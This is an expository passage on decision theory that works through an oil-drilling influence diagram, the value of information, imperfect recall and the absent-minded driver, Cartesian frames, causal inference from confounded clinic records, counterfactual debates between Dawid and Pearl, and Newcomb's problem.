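A script hosted by GeneNetwork, a genetics software project, builds the influence diagram and credits it to a textbook by Cowell and colleagues. Test and Drill are decision nodes, and Oil and Report are chance nodes. Report depends on Test and Oil, and takes a fourth value, "no result", if nobody runs the test. Information links run from Test and Report to Drill. One utility node holds the cost of the test and another the payoff from drilling.

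### Working backwards

Without a test, drilling is worth 0.5 × (−70) + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 20, so she would drill.

To find the value of testing, we first work out the drilling decision, assuming she already has the report. Open structure appears with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.35. The dry case contributes 0.15 of this, so the probability of a dry hole after open structure is 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43. The other entries are calculated the same way.

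| Report | Probability | Dry | Wet | Soaking | Value of drilling | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No structure | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 | −30.5 | leave |
| Open | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 32.9 | drill |
| Closed | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 87.5 | drill |

Before she reads the report, her expected payoff is 0.41 × 0 + 0.35 × 32.9 + 0.24 × 87.5 = 32.5. She can now use this number in place of the drilling decision when she decides whether to test. Testing is worth 32.5 − 10 = 22.5, which is more than the 20 she can expect without it. She should test, and then drill unless the test shows no structure.

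In general, the solution alternates between maximising over decisions and averaging over uncertain quantities. With t for the test decision, r for the report, d for the drilling decision and o for the oil, the value of the problem is

max over t of Σ over r of max over d of Σ over o of P(o) P(r | o, t) U(t, d, o)

The operations are written in the order in which she acts and learns. Suppose she runs the test, leaving out its cost. If the maximum over d comes before both sums, she must choose without reading the report, and the result is 20. If it comes between the sums, she chooses after reading the report, and the result is 32.5. If it comes after both, she knows how much oil there is when she chooses, and the result is 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 55.

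### The value of information

The value of information is the best expected utility with it minus the best expected utility without it, ignoring what it costs. For the seismic test this is 32.5 − 20 = 12.5, so she should pay 10 for the test but not 15. Perfect information about the oil is worth 55 − 20 = 35, and no test can be worth more to her.

She would have drilled anyway, so information helps her only when it stops her. The test does this when it shows no structure, and avoids an expected loss of 0.41 × 30.5 = 12.5. Perfect information would stop her whenever the hole was dry, which saves 0.5 × 70 = 35. A report of closed structure is welcome but changes nothing. (A test on the graph alone, which the case about choosing what to show a user explains, identifies the variables whose observation could have any value at all.)

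These subtractions assume that a dollar is worth the same to her however many she has. The Harvard version adds a wildcatter who has assets of 100 and dislikes risk. His utilities are worked out from which bets he says he would accept. On a scale where having nothing has utility 0 and having 400 has utility 1, having 40 has utility 0.25, 100 has 0.5 and 200 has 0.75. With straight lines between these points, drilling blind has an expected utility of 0.456, the best plan with the test has 0.495, and walking away has 0.5. Walking away is therefore his best choice, but only by 0.005, and a smooth curve through the same points can make testing the better choice.

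Risk aversion also changes the diagram. The cost of the test and the payoff from drilling can't stay in separate utility nodes whose values add up, because losing another 10 lowers utility more after losing 70. A single utility node with arrows from Test, Drill and Oil must replace them.

### No-forgetting

Working backwards relies on no-forgetting, the assumption that at each decision the agent knows her earlier decisions and everything she knew when she made them. This is why the diagram has a link from Test to Drill, although the link is redundant here because she can already infer from the value "no result" that she didn't test.

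*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) defines what game theorists call perfect recall. An agent has perfect recall if any two histories she can't tell apart when she has to choose contain the same sequence of information she received and actions she took.

With no-forgetting, she can solve the drilling decision first. Once she knows that she tested and saw open structure, the chance of oil is the same whether she chose to test by calculation or by tossing a coin. Her best response to open structure therefore doesn't depend on her policy for testing.

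Suppose instead that a head office orders the test, reads the report, and can send the rig only a red or a green signal. The office and the rig's crew have the same goal, so one can treat them as a single agent who forgets the report. Piccione and Rubinstein credit a 1957 paper by Isbell with this reading of imperfect recall, in which the decision-maker is an organisation.

What the rig should do on green now depends on the office's rule. Drilling on green is worth 55.1 if the office sends green after open or closed structure, but −30.5 if it sends green only after no structure. Two signals are enough for the best plan, which is still worth 22.5 after the cost of the test. But improving one rule at a time may never reach that plan. If the office always sends green and the rig always drills, the plan is worth only 10, yet neither can do better by changing its own rule alone.

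### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's main example involves a more extreme kind of forgetting. A man in a bar plans his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed one. So he may face the same decision twice without knowing it, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness.

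Any fixed plan has to treat both exits alike. Exiting gives 0 and continuing gives 1, so he can't plan to get home. He does better with a random device that he uses afresh at each exit. If he continues with probability p, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that random choice at a decision can beat every fixed plan only if there is absentmindedness, so random choice would not help the office and the rig.

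Suppose the driver has planned to continue for certain. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving the highway has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, compared with 1 for continuing. He now wants to abandon his plan, even though his preferences haven't changed and he knew all along that he would reach an exit.

The random plan has the same problem. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so when he reaches an exit, he assigns probability 0.6 to it being the first. If he now picks a new probability of continuing for this exit and any later one, his best choice is 1/3, not 2/3.

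*The Absent-Minded Driver*, a reply to Piccione and Rubinstein, questions their analysis and denies that there is any inconsistency, though it agrees that different considerations apply when planning and when acting. The main issue is what the driver controls when he is at an exit. The calculation that gave 1/3 lets him reset the rule for both exits. If he controls only the present choice and takes his behaviour at the other exit as fixed at p = 2/3, then exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein reach the same result in general when they treat the driver as several selves who act independently. In a later response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they wrote that their aim had been to expose major problems in the usual model of imperfect recall.

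An ordinary influence diagram with a decision node for each exit would let the driver use a different rule at each, so the modeller has to require that the two nodes share one rule. A Cartesian frame of the problem with fixed plans has two rows and one column, and neither entry is the world in which he gets home.

### Ten strategies

In the wildcatter's frame, her whole plan is a single choice. She has two options without the test and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 with it, one for each way of responding to the three possible reports. An environment specifies the amount of oil and the latent result, which is what the test would show if someone ran it. Each has three possible values, so there are nine environments. Each result column in the table below stands for three of them, one for each amount of oil.

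| Option | No structure | Open | Closed | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No test | leave | leave | leave | 0 |
| No test | drill | drill | drill | 20 |
| Test | leave | leave | leave | −10 |
| Test | drill | leave | leave | −22.5 |
| Test | leave | drill | leave | 1.5 |
| Test | leave | leave | drill | 11 |
| Test | drill | drill | leave | −11 |
| Test | drill | leave | drill | −1.5 |
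| Test | leave | drill | drill | 22.5 |
| Test | drill | drill | drill | 10 |

Each possible world must specify what the test would show, even if nobody runs it, because otherwise "the test would show closed structure" would not be an event. The influence diagram has no node for this latent result, since its Report node takes the value "no result" when the test is not run.

In the whole frame, she can't observe whether the test would show closed structure. To observe this, she would need an option that combines the two without the test, but the frame has no row in which she skips the test and drills if it would show closed structure and leaves without drilling if it wouldn't.

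Now suppose she commits to testing, which deletes the first two rows and leaves eight. Each remaining row is a rule for responding to the report. For any two of these rules, the eight also include the rule that follows one if the report is closed structure and the other if it is anything else, so the latent result is now observable. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent after a commitment as a subagent of the agent before it. The case of the two vault keys develops this idea.

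The event "she receives a report of closed structure" is not observable in the whole frame for a different reason. If the latent result is closed, she receives the report if and only if she tests. Some columns are therefore mixed, so the event is not observable by the lemma from the umbrella case.

### Recovering time from the table

A commitment to test doesn't specify what she learns if she decides not to test. Garrabrant's *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020) defines a moment in a way that covers both possibilities, as a partition of the possible worlds into groups whose worlds agree on everything up to that moment. After the test decision but before the report, there are two groups, the worlds with a test and those without.

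The next step is to externalise the decision, which means treating it as part of the environment. The ten rows divide into a set of two untested options and a set of eight tested ones. In the new frame, the environment chooses one of these sets, and the agent chooses a row from each in case that set is selected. She has 2 × 8 = 16 options, and there are 2 × 9 = 18 environments. An event is observable after a given time if it is observable in the frame that results from externalising everything up to that time.

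After the test decision, the wildcatter observes whether there is a report and, if so, what it contains. She still doesn't observe the latent result, because without a test she can't make her drilling depend on it.

It seems odd that she has more options after losing control of a decision. Garrabrant notes the same thing in an example where Yosef picks the first digit of a binary number, Zoe picks the second and Yosef picks the third. Yosef starts with eight options and has sixteen once his first digit belongs to the environment, because each option must now specify what he would do after either first digit.

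Externalising more and more of the wildcatter's choices gives a sequence of frames.

| Stage | Options | Environments | She controls | She observes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any decision | 10 | 9 | testing and drilling | nothing |
| After the test decision | 16 | 18 | drilling | whether there was a test, and any report |
| After both decisions | 1 | 90 | nothing | everything |

Garrabrant proves the general result that as the partitions become finer, the set of controllable events can only shrink and the set of observable events can only grow. He calls time a kind of ritual in which an agent trades control of the world for the ability to condition on it.

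In this sense, a table alone can contain an order of events. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* compares the project to inferring a game's extensive form from its normal-form table. The extensive form is a tree that shows who moves when and what they know at each point. Going from the tree to the table is routine. The wildcatter's tree gives 32 strategies, because there are two choices about the test and sixteen ways to respond to "no result" and the three reports. Many differ only in plans for situations that never arise, and deleting the duplicates leaves the ten rows above.

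Recovering the order of decisions from the table is harder. Suppose the ten-row table has no labels on its rows or columns, and we want to know whether testing comes before drilling. Externalising the test decision makes the report observable, as we have seen, but externalising the drilling decision does not. Externalising drilling sorts the rows into eight groups according to when the agent drills, and the group in which she always drills contains one option with the test and one without. She can still decide whether a report exists, so some columns remain mixed. The report is therefore available for the drilling decision but not for the test decision, so the test comes first.

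The table doesn't always show the order of decisions. If the wildcatter also had to choose a colour for the rig and learned nothing between that choice and the decision to test, the table would be the same whichever came first. Someone also has to propose the partitions before the method can check whether an event is observable after each one.

### Updateful and updateless observation

In the updateful view of observation, an agent treats every world that conflicts with what she observes as impossible. In the updateless view, those worlds remain, but her choice after the observation has no effect on them.

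Cartesian frames can express both views exactly. If the wildcatter has committed to testing, her frame has eight rows and nine columns. The updateful version assumes a test result, such as closed structure, and deletes the columns for the other results. Removing duplicate rows then gives a two-by-three matrix, whose rows are drill and leave and whose columns are the three amounts of oil. Open structure and no structure each give another matrix of that size. The original frame is the product of these three matrices, combined as the rain and sun agents were in the umbrella case, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 columns.

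The updateless version treats the wildcatter as a team of three agents, one for each result. Each agent chooses whether to drill if its result appears, and that choice has no effect if another result appears. Together the three can do exactly what the wildcatter can do. For any finite list of possible results, she observes which one occurs exactly when her frame splits up in the updateful way. The same is true of the updateless way, except for degenerate frames with no options.

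The two views also correspond to two ways of finding the best plan. Working backwards is updateful, because the wildcatter compares 87.5 for drilling with 0 for leaving once the test has shown closed structure. In the updateless method, which compares the ten rows, drilling rather than leaving after closed structure adds 21 to the expected profit of any plan that includes the test. This is 87.5 multiplied by 0.24, the probability of closed structure, so both methods always lead to the same choice here.

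The updateless and updateful descriptions diverge when observation is only approximate. Suppose a clerk passes the test result to the driller but misreports 1% of open structures as closed. The driller's choice after hearing "closed" now takes effect in some worlds with open structure, which together have probability 0.0035. She observes the clerk's report but no longer observes the test result, and neither way of splitting the frame by test result works exactly. The updateless description is still nearly right, because her response to "closed" has very little effect in worlds without closed structure. The updateful description has no equally natural way to be nearly right, since it either deletes those worlds or keeps them.

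*Time in Cartesian Frames* applies the same distinction to time. In the updateful view, possible worlds disappear as time passes, while in the updateless view they all remain and split into finer groups, as in the partitions above. Garrabrant considers the updateless view better motivated. The choice matters more when an agent's response to one observation affects worlds in which she observes something else, as it can in Newcomb's problem.

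### A plan as a sequence of interventions

A structural causal model of the wildcatter's problem has equations for the oil, the latent result, the report and the profit. The report equals the latent result if she tests, and is "no result" otherwise. Her plan is then a sequence of interventions, the later of which depends on an observation:

1. Set do(Test = yes).
2. Observe Report.
3. Set do(Drill = yes) if the report is open or closed structure, and do(Drill = no) if it is no structure.

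The last step is the same as replacing the equation for Drill with a function of Report. Under this plan, the probability of each combination of oil and report is P(o) P(r | o, Test = yes), since the interventions remove any factors for Test and Drill. The expected profit under these probabilities is again 22.5. The fixed sequence do(Test = yes), do(Drill = yes) gives only 10, because she pays for the report and then ignores it.

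The arrows limit what a later intervention can depend on. Her drilling can depend on the report, which comes before it, but not on the profit, which comes after. But oil also comes before drilling, and nothing in the equations rules out a plan that sets Drill according to the amount of oil in the ground. That plan needs no test and would be worth 55. To exclude it, the modeller must list the variables that each intervention may use. An influence diagram supplies this list through its information links, and a Cartesian frame excludes the plan by having no row for it. *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) combines causal graphs and influence diagrams in causal games, which extend Pearl's three levels of causal questions to models with several decision-makers.

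## Treating a patient: acting, observing and predicting

The wildcatter knew the chance of every outcome before she chose. A doctor who is new to a clinic may have only its records, and what they contain depends on how her predecessors chose whom to treat. Suppose that half the clinic's patients have a severe form of an illness and half a mild form, and that her predecessors treated 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. These shares of patients recovered:

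| | Treated | Untreated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **severe** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **mild** | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The treatment helps in both rows. Yet records that leave out severity show that 63% of treated patients recovered, compared with 76% of untreated patients.

### Seeing a treatment and giving one

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 500 are severely ill and 500 mildly ill. The earlier doctors treated 450 severe patients, of whom 270 recovered, and 50 mild ones, of whom 45 recovered, so the recovery rate among the treated was 315 out of 500, or 0.63. They left 50 severe patients untreated, of whom 20 recovered, and 450 mild ones, of whom 360 recovered, so the rate among the untreated was 380 out of 500, or 0.76. The treated group did worse because nine in ten of its members were severely ill before treatment.

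The causal graph has three arrows: Severity → Treatment, Severity → Recovery and Treatment → Recovery. The intervention do(treat) overrides the doctors' habits and does not change the patients' severity. If the clinic treats all 1,000 patients, 300 severe and 450 mild ones recover, so the probability of recovery is 0.75. If it treats nobody, 200 severe and 400 mild ones recover, so the probability is 0.60.

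With s for severity, the two calculations for treatment are

P(recovery | treated) = Σ over s of P(s | treated) P(recovery | s, treated)

P(recovery | do(treat)) = Σ over s of P(s) P(recovery | s, treated)

They differ only in the weight on severe cases, which is 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

Each number answers a different question. An insurer who knows only that one of the old doctors treated a certain patient should predict recovery with probability 0.63. The new doctor, deciding what to do with her next patient, should compare 0.75 with 0.60. If she compared 0.63 with 0.76 instead, she would withhold the treatment, and 15 fewer patients in every 100 would recover than if she gave it. (Some decision theorists do defend choosing by conditional probabilities, though mainly in problems like Newcomb's, the next case.)

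She doesn't need to examine her patient to make this choice, since she would treat a severe case and a mild one the same way. Severity therefore has no value of information in her influence diagram. But she does need to know how severe the cases in the records were to calculate 0.75 and 0.60.

### A node for the regime

Her influence diagram can't represent the old doctors' habits in choosing treatments, because its decision node has no probabilities. A Bayesian network of the records includes those habits but has no decision node. The statistician Philip Dawid combines the two by adding a node that shows who chooses the treatment. He introduced these diagrams in 2002, and *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) sets out the assumptions needed to use them.

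The regime node F has three values. Under "treat" and "withhold", someone imposes that choice on the patient. Under "idle", the usual doctors decide. Like a decision node, F has no probability distribution. For the clinic the arrows are

- F → Treatment ← Severity
- Severity → Recovery
- Treatment → Recovery

If the diagram had no Severity node, the missing arrow from F to Recovery would mean that Recovery is independent of F given Treatment. A treated patient would then have the same probability of recovery whether a doctor chose the treatment in the usual way or someone imposed it. At this clinic, the probability is 0.63 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

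With Severity in the diagram, d-separation gives the right answer. Treatment is a collider between F and Severity, so conditioning on it opens the path F → Treatment ← Severity → Recovery. Under the idle regime, a patient who had the treatment is likely to have been severely ill, while under an imposed regime treatment is independent of severity. Conditioning on Severity as well blocks the path, so the four recovery rates in the first table hold in every regime. The equal split between severe and mild also holds in every regime. Dawid calls a variable with these two properties a sufficient covariate, and the calculation of 0.75 and 0.60 requires only these two properties.

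To say when such assumptions are reasonable, Dawid separates being selected for treatment from receiving it. In the records, the patients selected are exactly those treated, but we can still ask how a selected patient would fare if someone prevented the treatment. Nine in ten selected patients are severe cases, so their chance of recovery without treatment is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. The other entries are calculated in the same way.

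| | With treatment | Without treatment | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected for treatment | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Not selected | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| All patients | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The records contain only 0.63 and 0.76, and comparing them means comparing different kinds of patient. We can fill in 0.44 and 0.87 only by assuming that, among patients of equal severity, selection carries no further information about who will recover. We can't test this assumption from the records, because they include no selected patient who went untreated. If the doctors also favoured patients with family at home to care for them, the calculation would be wrong and we couldn't tell from the data. The usual remedy is to choose patients by coin toss, because a coin toss has no connection with anyone's health.

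Pearl used a node like F in 1993 and soon dropped it. In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) explains that the causal knowledge has to be in the graph before anyone can add the node, so the node only adds clutter. If F is attached to Treatment, the graph Treatment → Recovery implies that imposing treatment may change recovery, while Treatment ← Recovery implies that it can't. The modeller must therefore already know which way the arrow points. Pearl thinks people store such knowledge as a picture of which variables "listen to" which others, not as a list of independencies.

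Dawid (2022) answers in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality: Response to Pearl* that he starts from a graph that already includes F, rather than adding F to a graph that only describes observations. He reads Pearl's causal graph as the same graph with the regime nodes left implicit. For interventions, this seems right, and the disagreement is mostly about which drawing is clearer. Pearl's has fewer nodes, but Dawid's shows the assumption that probabilities carry over from one regime to another, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Pearl has a better case with statements like "the moon causes tides", since nobody can set the moon's position. Dawid concedes that his account is about what an outside agent can do, but he suggests extending it to regimes that involve no intervention, such as different hospitals where the same test has the same error rates.

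### Causes from acts and states

Dawid treats an agent's ability to manipulate something as basic and doesn't define it. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter (1995) try to define cause using only the acts, states and outcomes of Savage's decision tables.

A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, in every possible state, it would take the same value whatever the agent chose. For example, the weather is unresponsive to the decision to take an umbrella, but whether the agent gets wet is responsive. An unresponsive variable is always probabilistically independent of the decision, but an independent variable can still be responsive. Suppose someone bets on a fair coin, and the person who tosses it doesn't know the bet. The chance of winning is 1/2 for either bet, so winning is independent of the choice. But however the coin lands, the other bet would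 have had the opposite result, so winning is responsive.

Heckerman and Shachter need a conditional version of unresponsiveness to define causes other than the decision itself. X is unresponsive to a decision "in states limited by Y" if, in every possible state, any two acts that give Y the same value also give X the same value. A set C of variables is a cause of X, with respect to the decision, if X is unresponsive in states limited by C and no proper subset of C meets this condition.

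Their main example is a doctor who can only recommend a drug. The patient may or may not take it, and may or may not be cured. There are two acts, each with four possible consequences, so there are at most 4 × 4 = 16 states. In four of them, the patient does the same thing about the drug after either recommendation but is cured after only one of them. If the doctor considers those four states impossible, the cure is unresponsive to her recommendation in states limited by taking the drug. Since the cure responds to the recommendation in some of the other states, taking the drug is a cause of the cure with respect to the recommendation.

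Under this definition, whether sex is a cause of breast cancer can depend on the decision being considered. Someone may believe that changing a person's chromosomes at conception would alter the risk of breast cancer but that a sex-change operation at birth would not. Sex is then a cause with respect to the first decision but not the second. Heckerman and Shachter consider this an advantage, since speakers have to specify which change they mean. It's also a drawback for anyone who thinks that causes existed before there was anyone to make decisions, although the definition does allow decisions that nobody could carry out.

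In the clinic, the new doctor gives the treatment herself, so there are only two acts and two outcomes. This leaves four kinds of patient:

- helped: recovers only with treatment
- hurt: recovers only without it
- always recovers
- never recovers

Heckerman and Shachter call a variable like this patient type a mapping variable, because each of its values is a complete rule for getting from treatment to outcome. An influence diagram is in what they call canonical form if every variable that responds to the decisions is a descendant of a decision and is fixed exactly by its parents. All the uncertainty then sits in variables that the decisions can't affect. In canonical form the clinic's diagram is

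Severity → Type → Recovery ← Treatment

The arrow from Severity to Type is there because severe patients are less likely to be the kind who always recover.

This form is nearly the same as a structural causal model. Heckerman and Shachter prove that if every variable has its own intervention, a canonical diagram gives Pearl's equations, with the mapping variables as the noise. Their version is more compact because it doesn't need the noise terms to be independent. The clinic's canonical diagram needs seven probabilities, one for severity and three for the patient's type at each level of severity. With independent noise, the noise term for Recovery must cover all 16 ways treatment and severity can determine the outcome, so the equations need 16 probabilities, 15 for that term and one for severity.

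### The patient as a frame

With the four types of patient as columns, and severity left out of the possible worlds, the doctor's frame is:

| | helped | hurt | always recovers | never recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **treat** | treated, recovers | treated, doesn't recover | treated, recovers | treated, doesn't recover |
| **withhold** | untreated, doesn't recover | untreated, recovers | untreated, recovers | untreated, doesn't recover |

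An event is unresponsive to the doctor's choice if every column lies entirely inside it or entirely outside it. By the lemma from the umbrella case, every observable event meets this condition, so whatever she can observe is unresponsive. Heckerman and Shachter reach the same conclusion by reasoning that a responsive variable is to some degree under the decision-maker's control, so she can't observe it before she chooses. Recovery is responsive, because each of the first two columns lies partly inside it and partly outside it. Severity is unresponsive if we add it to the possible worlds, but with only these two rows the doctor can't observe it, just as the umbrella carrier who chose blind couldn't observe the rain.

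A column fixes what happens to one patient under both acts, although nobody will see both. The probabilities of recovery under the two interventions don't determine how common each column is. Let h be the share of patients who are helped. The patients who recover under do(treat) are those who are helped and those who always recover, so those who always recover make up 0.75 − h. The patients who recover under do(withhold) are those who are hurt and those who always recover, so those who are hurt make up 0.60 − (0.75 − h) = h − 0.15. The rest never recover and make up 0.40 − h. No share can be negative, so h lies between 0.15 and 0.40.

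| | Fewest helped | Most helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| helped | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| hurt | 0 | 0.25 |
| always recovers | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| never recovers | 0.25 | 0 |

At one extreme, the treatment never harms anyone. At the other, it prevents a quarter of patients from recovering, and choosing correctly whether to treat each patient would cure them all. An experiment comparing treated with untreated patients, however large, would give the same results in both cases.

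Knowing severity doesn't narrow the range either. The share helped is between 0.2 and 0.6 among severe patients and between 0.1 and 0.2 among mild ones. The lower bounds average to 0.15 and the upper bounds to 0.40, which is the same range as before. The old doctors' records add nothing, because within each level of severity they contain only the recovery rates we already used.

A frame therefore depends on assumptions about counterfactuals even before anyone assigns it probabilities. It has a "hurt" column only if the treatment sometimes prevents a recovery. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* makes this explicit by describing the environment as the agent's uncertainty about the set of counterfactuals. A single column with the entries "a 0.75 chance of recovery" and "a 0.60 chance of recovery" would avoid these assumptions. But a chance of recovery doesn't fully specify what happens, so the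 entries would no longer be possible worlds in the usual sense.

The extra content makes no difference to the choice between the two rows, because the treated row is worth h + (0.75 − h) = 0.75 whatever h is. This is why Dawid leaves counterfactuals out. A decision-maker needs to know the distribution of outcomes under each act, but not how the outcomes under different acts are related. He calls these distributions hypothetical because, before anyone has acted, they contradict no known fact.

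### An effect without control

Treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.15, but the doctor doesn't control recovery in this frame. Each row contains both recoveries and failures, even at the two extremes, where one of the columns disappears. An agent who controls an event can move its probability from 0 to 1, and few medical treatments come close to that.

The operation of assuming, which deletes columns, restores her control. If we assume that treatment would help the patient, only the first column remains. Treating the patient then guarantees recovery, and withholding treatment rules it out.

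This assumption is harder to check than the one about the meteor. We can observe whether a meteor has struck, but when a treated patient recovers, no observation of her can show whether the treatment helped or she would have recovered anyway. So the statement "the doctor controls recovery for patients who respond to the treatment" is true in the frame, but the doctor can't use it to identify which of the waiting patients will respond.

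She can also lack control when her choice makes a difference in every column. Suppose we keep only the helped and the hurt patients. The outcome then always depends on what she does, but each row still contains one recovery and one failure, so she has no control over it. She would need a third row, in which she treats the helped and withholds the drug from the hurt, to ensure recovery, and a fourth row that does the reverse to prevent it. A drug that helps half of all patients and hurts the other half is like the bet on the coin, because the choice affects the outcome in every case but doesn't change the probability of success.

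The frame also leaves out the usual doctors' habits in selecting patients, which made the records misleading. We could add a row called "leave it to the usual doctors", which corresponds to Dawid's idle regime, and split each column according to whether they would select that patient. But these doctors sometimes treated mild cases and sometimes passed over severe ones, so every combination is possible. The frame doesn't include how often each occurs, just as it didn't include the forecaster's accuracy. A structural causal model includes those frequencies in its equation for Treatment.

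### Does it matter who would have recovered anyway?

Pearl also objects that the regime node stops at the second level of his hierarchy. It can express every question about interventions but no counterfactual ones, which he says excludes subjects such as personalised treatment. In *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), Mueller and Pearl argue that a doctor should want to know how an individual would respond both with and without treatment, and that observational records can sometimes add to what an experiment reveals about this.

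Suppose that in an experiment, half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug might do nothing, or it might help half the patients and hurt the other half. Outside the experiment, where patients choose for themselves, half take the drug and none of them recover, while everyone who declines it recovers. A patient whom the drug helps would either take it and recover or decline it and not recover, and there are no such patients. So the drug helps nobody, and since both groups in the experiment recovered at the same rate, it hurts nobody either.

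*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) objects that this apparent success for counterfactual reasoning rests on an unfair comparison, because Mueller and Pearl give the observational records only to the counterfactual analysis. In the example, we can treat a patient's own choice as an ordinary covariate, like severity. Those who would choose the drug recover with probability 0 when they take it. The average under treatment is 0.5, so those who would decline it must recover with probability 1 if someone gives it to them. The same calculation for going without the drug also gives 0 for those who would choose it and 1 for those who would decline it. The drug therefore has no effect in either group, and we can establish this without comparing two outcomes for one person. The *Rejoinder* proves that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two approaches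 always agree about whether a treatment does harm.

The columns also matter because a doctor might regard a death her drug causes as worse than one it fails to prevent. Suppose a health authority counts each recovery as 1 and subtracts a further 1 for each patient whom treatment hurts. Treating everyone in the clinic then scores 0.75 − (h − 0.15), or 0.90 − h, and treating nobody scores 0.60. The authority should treat if h is below 0.30 and withhold treatment if it is above. Since h may be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.40, no experiment that compares treated with untreated patients can show which choice is right. If the authority withholds treatment, 15 fewer patients in every 100 recover.

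*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes this objection in general form. When the outcome is death, the policy that is best by a counterfactual standard will generally let more people die. This is close to true by definition, since the rival policy is the one that minimises deaths, and someone who thinks that doctors have a special duty not to cause harm may accept the additional deaths. Dawid and Senn (2023) call the approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. The dependence on h seems a more serious difficulty, because even someone who accepts the duty can't tell what it requires.

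The columns are more useful when the doctor can order a test. If a perfect test revealed each patient's type, she would treat only the patients whom treatment helps, and everyone would recover except those who never do, with or without treatment. The recovery rate would be 0.60 + h, so the test would add between 0 and 0.25. Heckerman and Shachter use mapping variables this way to put an upper limit on the value of any real test. The limit is useful before a test exists. Once there is one, its result is another covariate, and an experiment that records it gives the doctor all the information she needs without referring to types.

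No new experiment can answer questions about the past. Suppose the new doctor treats every patient, one of them recovers, and a court asks whether that patient would have recovered without treatment. Heckerman and Shachter use two copies of the canonical diagram, one for what happened and one for what would have happened, with a single Type node shared between them. The probability that the patient would have recovered anyway is (0.75 − h) / 0.75, which is between 0.47 and 0.80. Dawid thinks that structural models applied to such questions are "beset by unresolvable ambiguities", and he doubts that the noise must be the same in the actual case and the imagined one. A frame builds in that assumption by putting both outcomes in one column.

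## Newcomb's problem: when the choice has been predicted

The new doctor at the clinic could disregard her predecessors' habits because her choice of treatment carried no information about how ill her patient was. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice does carry information about a fact she can no longer change.

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor examined her and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected her to take only that box. The predictor has been right in 99% of cases. The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed the problem in print in 1969, and Neal (2026) writes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate since then have produced no consensus.

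Neal requires the predictor to be right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of those who take both. An overall accuracy of 99% is not enough, because if 99 people in 100 take one box, a predictor with no skill can reach it by filling the box for everybody. Anyone who takes both boxes then gets the extra $1,000 as well as the million.

### News and effects

Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her choosing it. In other words, she picks the act that would be the best news. With dollars as utilities, the values are

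- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

Under causal decision theory, only the effects of an act count. Nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. If p is her probability that it is full, the values are

- one box: 1,000,000p
- both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both is better by 1,000 whatever p is.

The two theories can disagree even when the predictor is far less than 99% accurate. With accuracy R, the evidential calculation favours one box if 1,000,000R is more than 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000, which holds for any R above 0.5005. Neal argues that one could therefore stage the problem today, with a predictor that uses ordinary statistical patterns in people's histories. He thinks the right choice there is to take both boxes.

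Evidential theorists point out that their agents nearly always leave as millionaires and causal agents almost never do. Causal theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards a certain kind of person, and has already given or withheld the reward by the time anyone chooses. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes to measure a theory by imagining an intervention, such as an education programme, that makes a whole population follow it. In Newcomb's problem, the timing of the intervention matters. If it comes before the predictor examines people, those who learn to take one box average 990,000 and those who learn to take both boxes average 11,000. If it comes after the boxes are filled, those who learn to take both boxes average 1,000 more than those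 who learn to take one.

Defenders of causal theory have their own case against evidential theory. Stern calls it Big Tobacco's Dream in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*. In this story, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but a gene causes both the cancer and a tendency to smoke. Someone who would enjoy smoking can't affect whether she has the gene, but smoking would be evidence that she has it, so evidential theory counts against smoking. Pearl (2021) similarly objects in *Causation and Decision Theory* that people who choose by conditional probabilities would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely.

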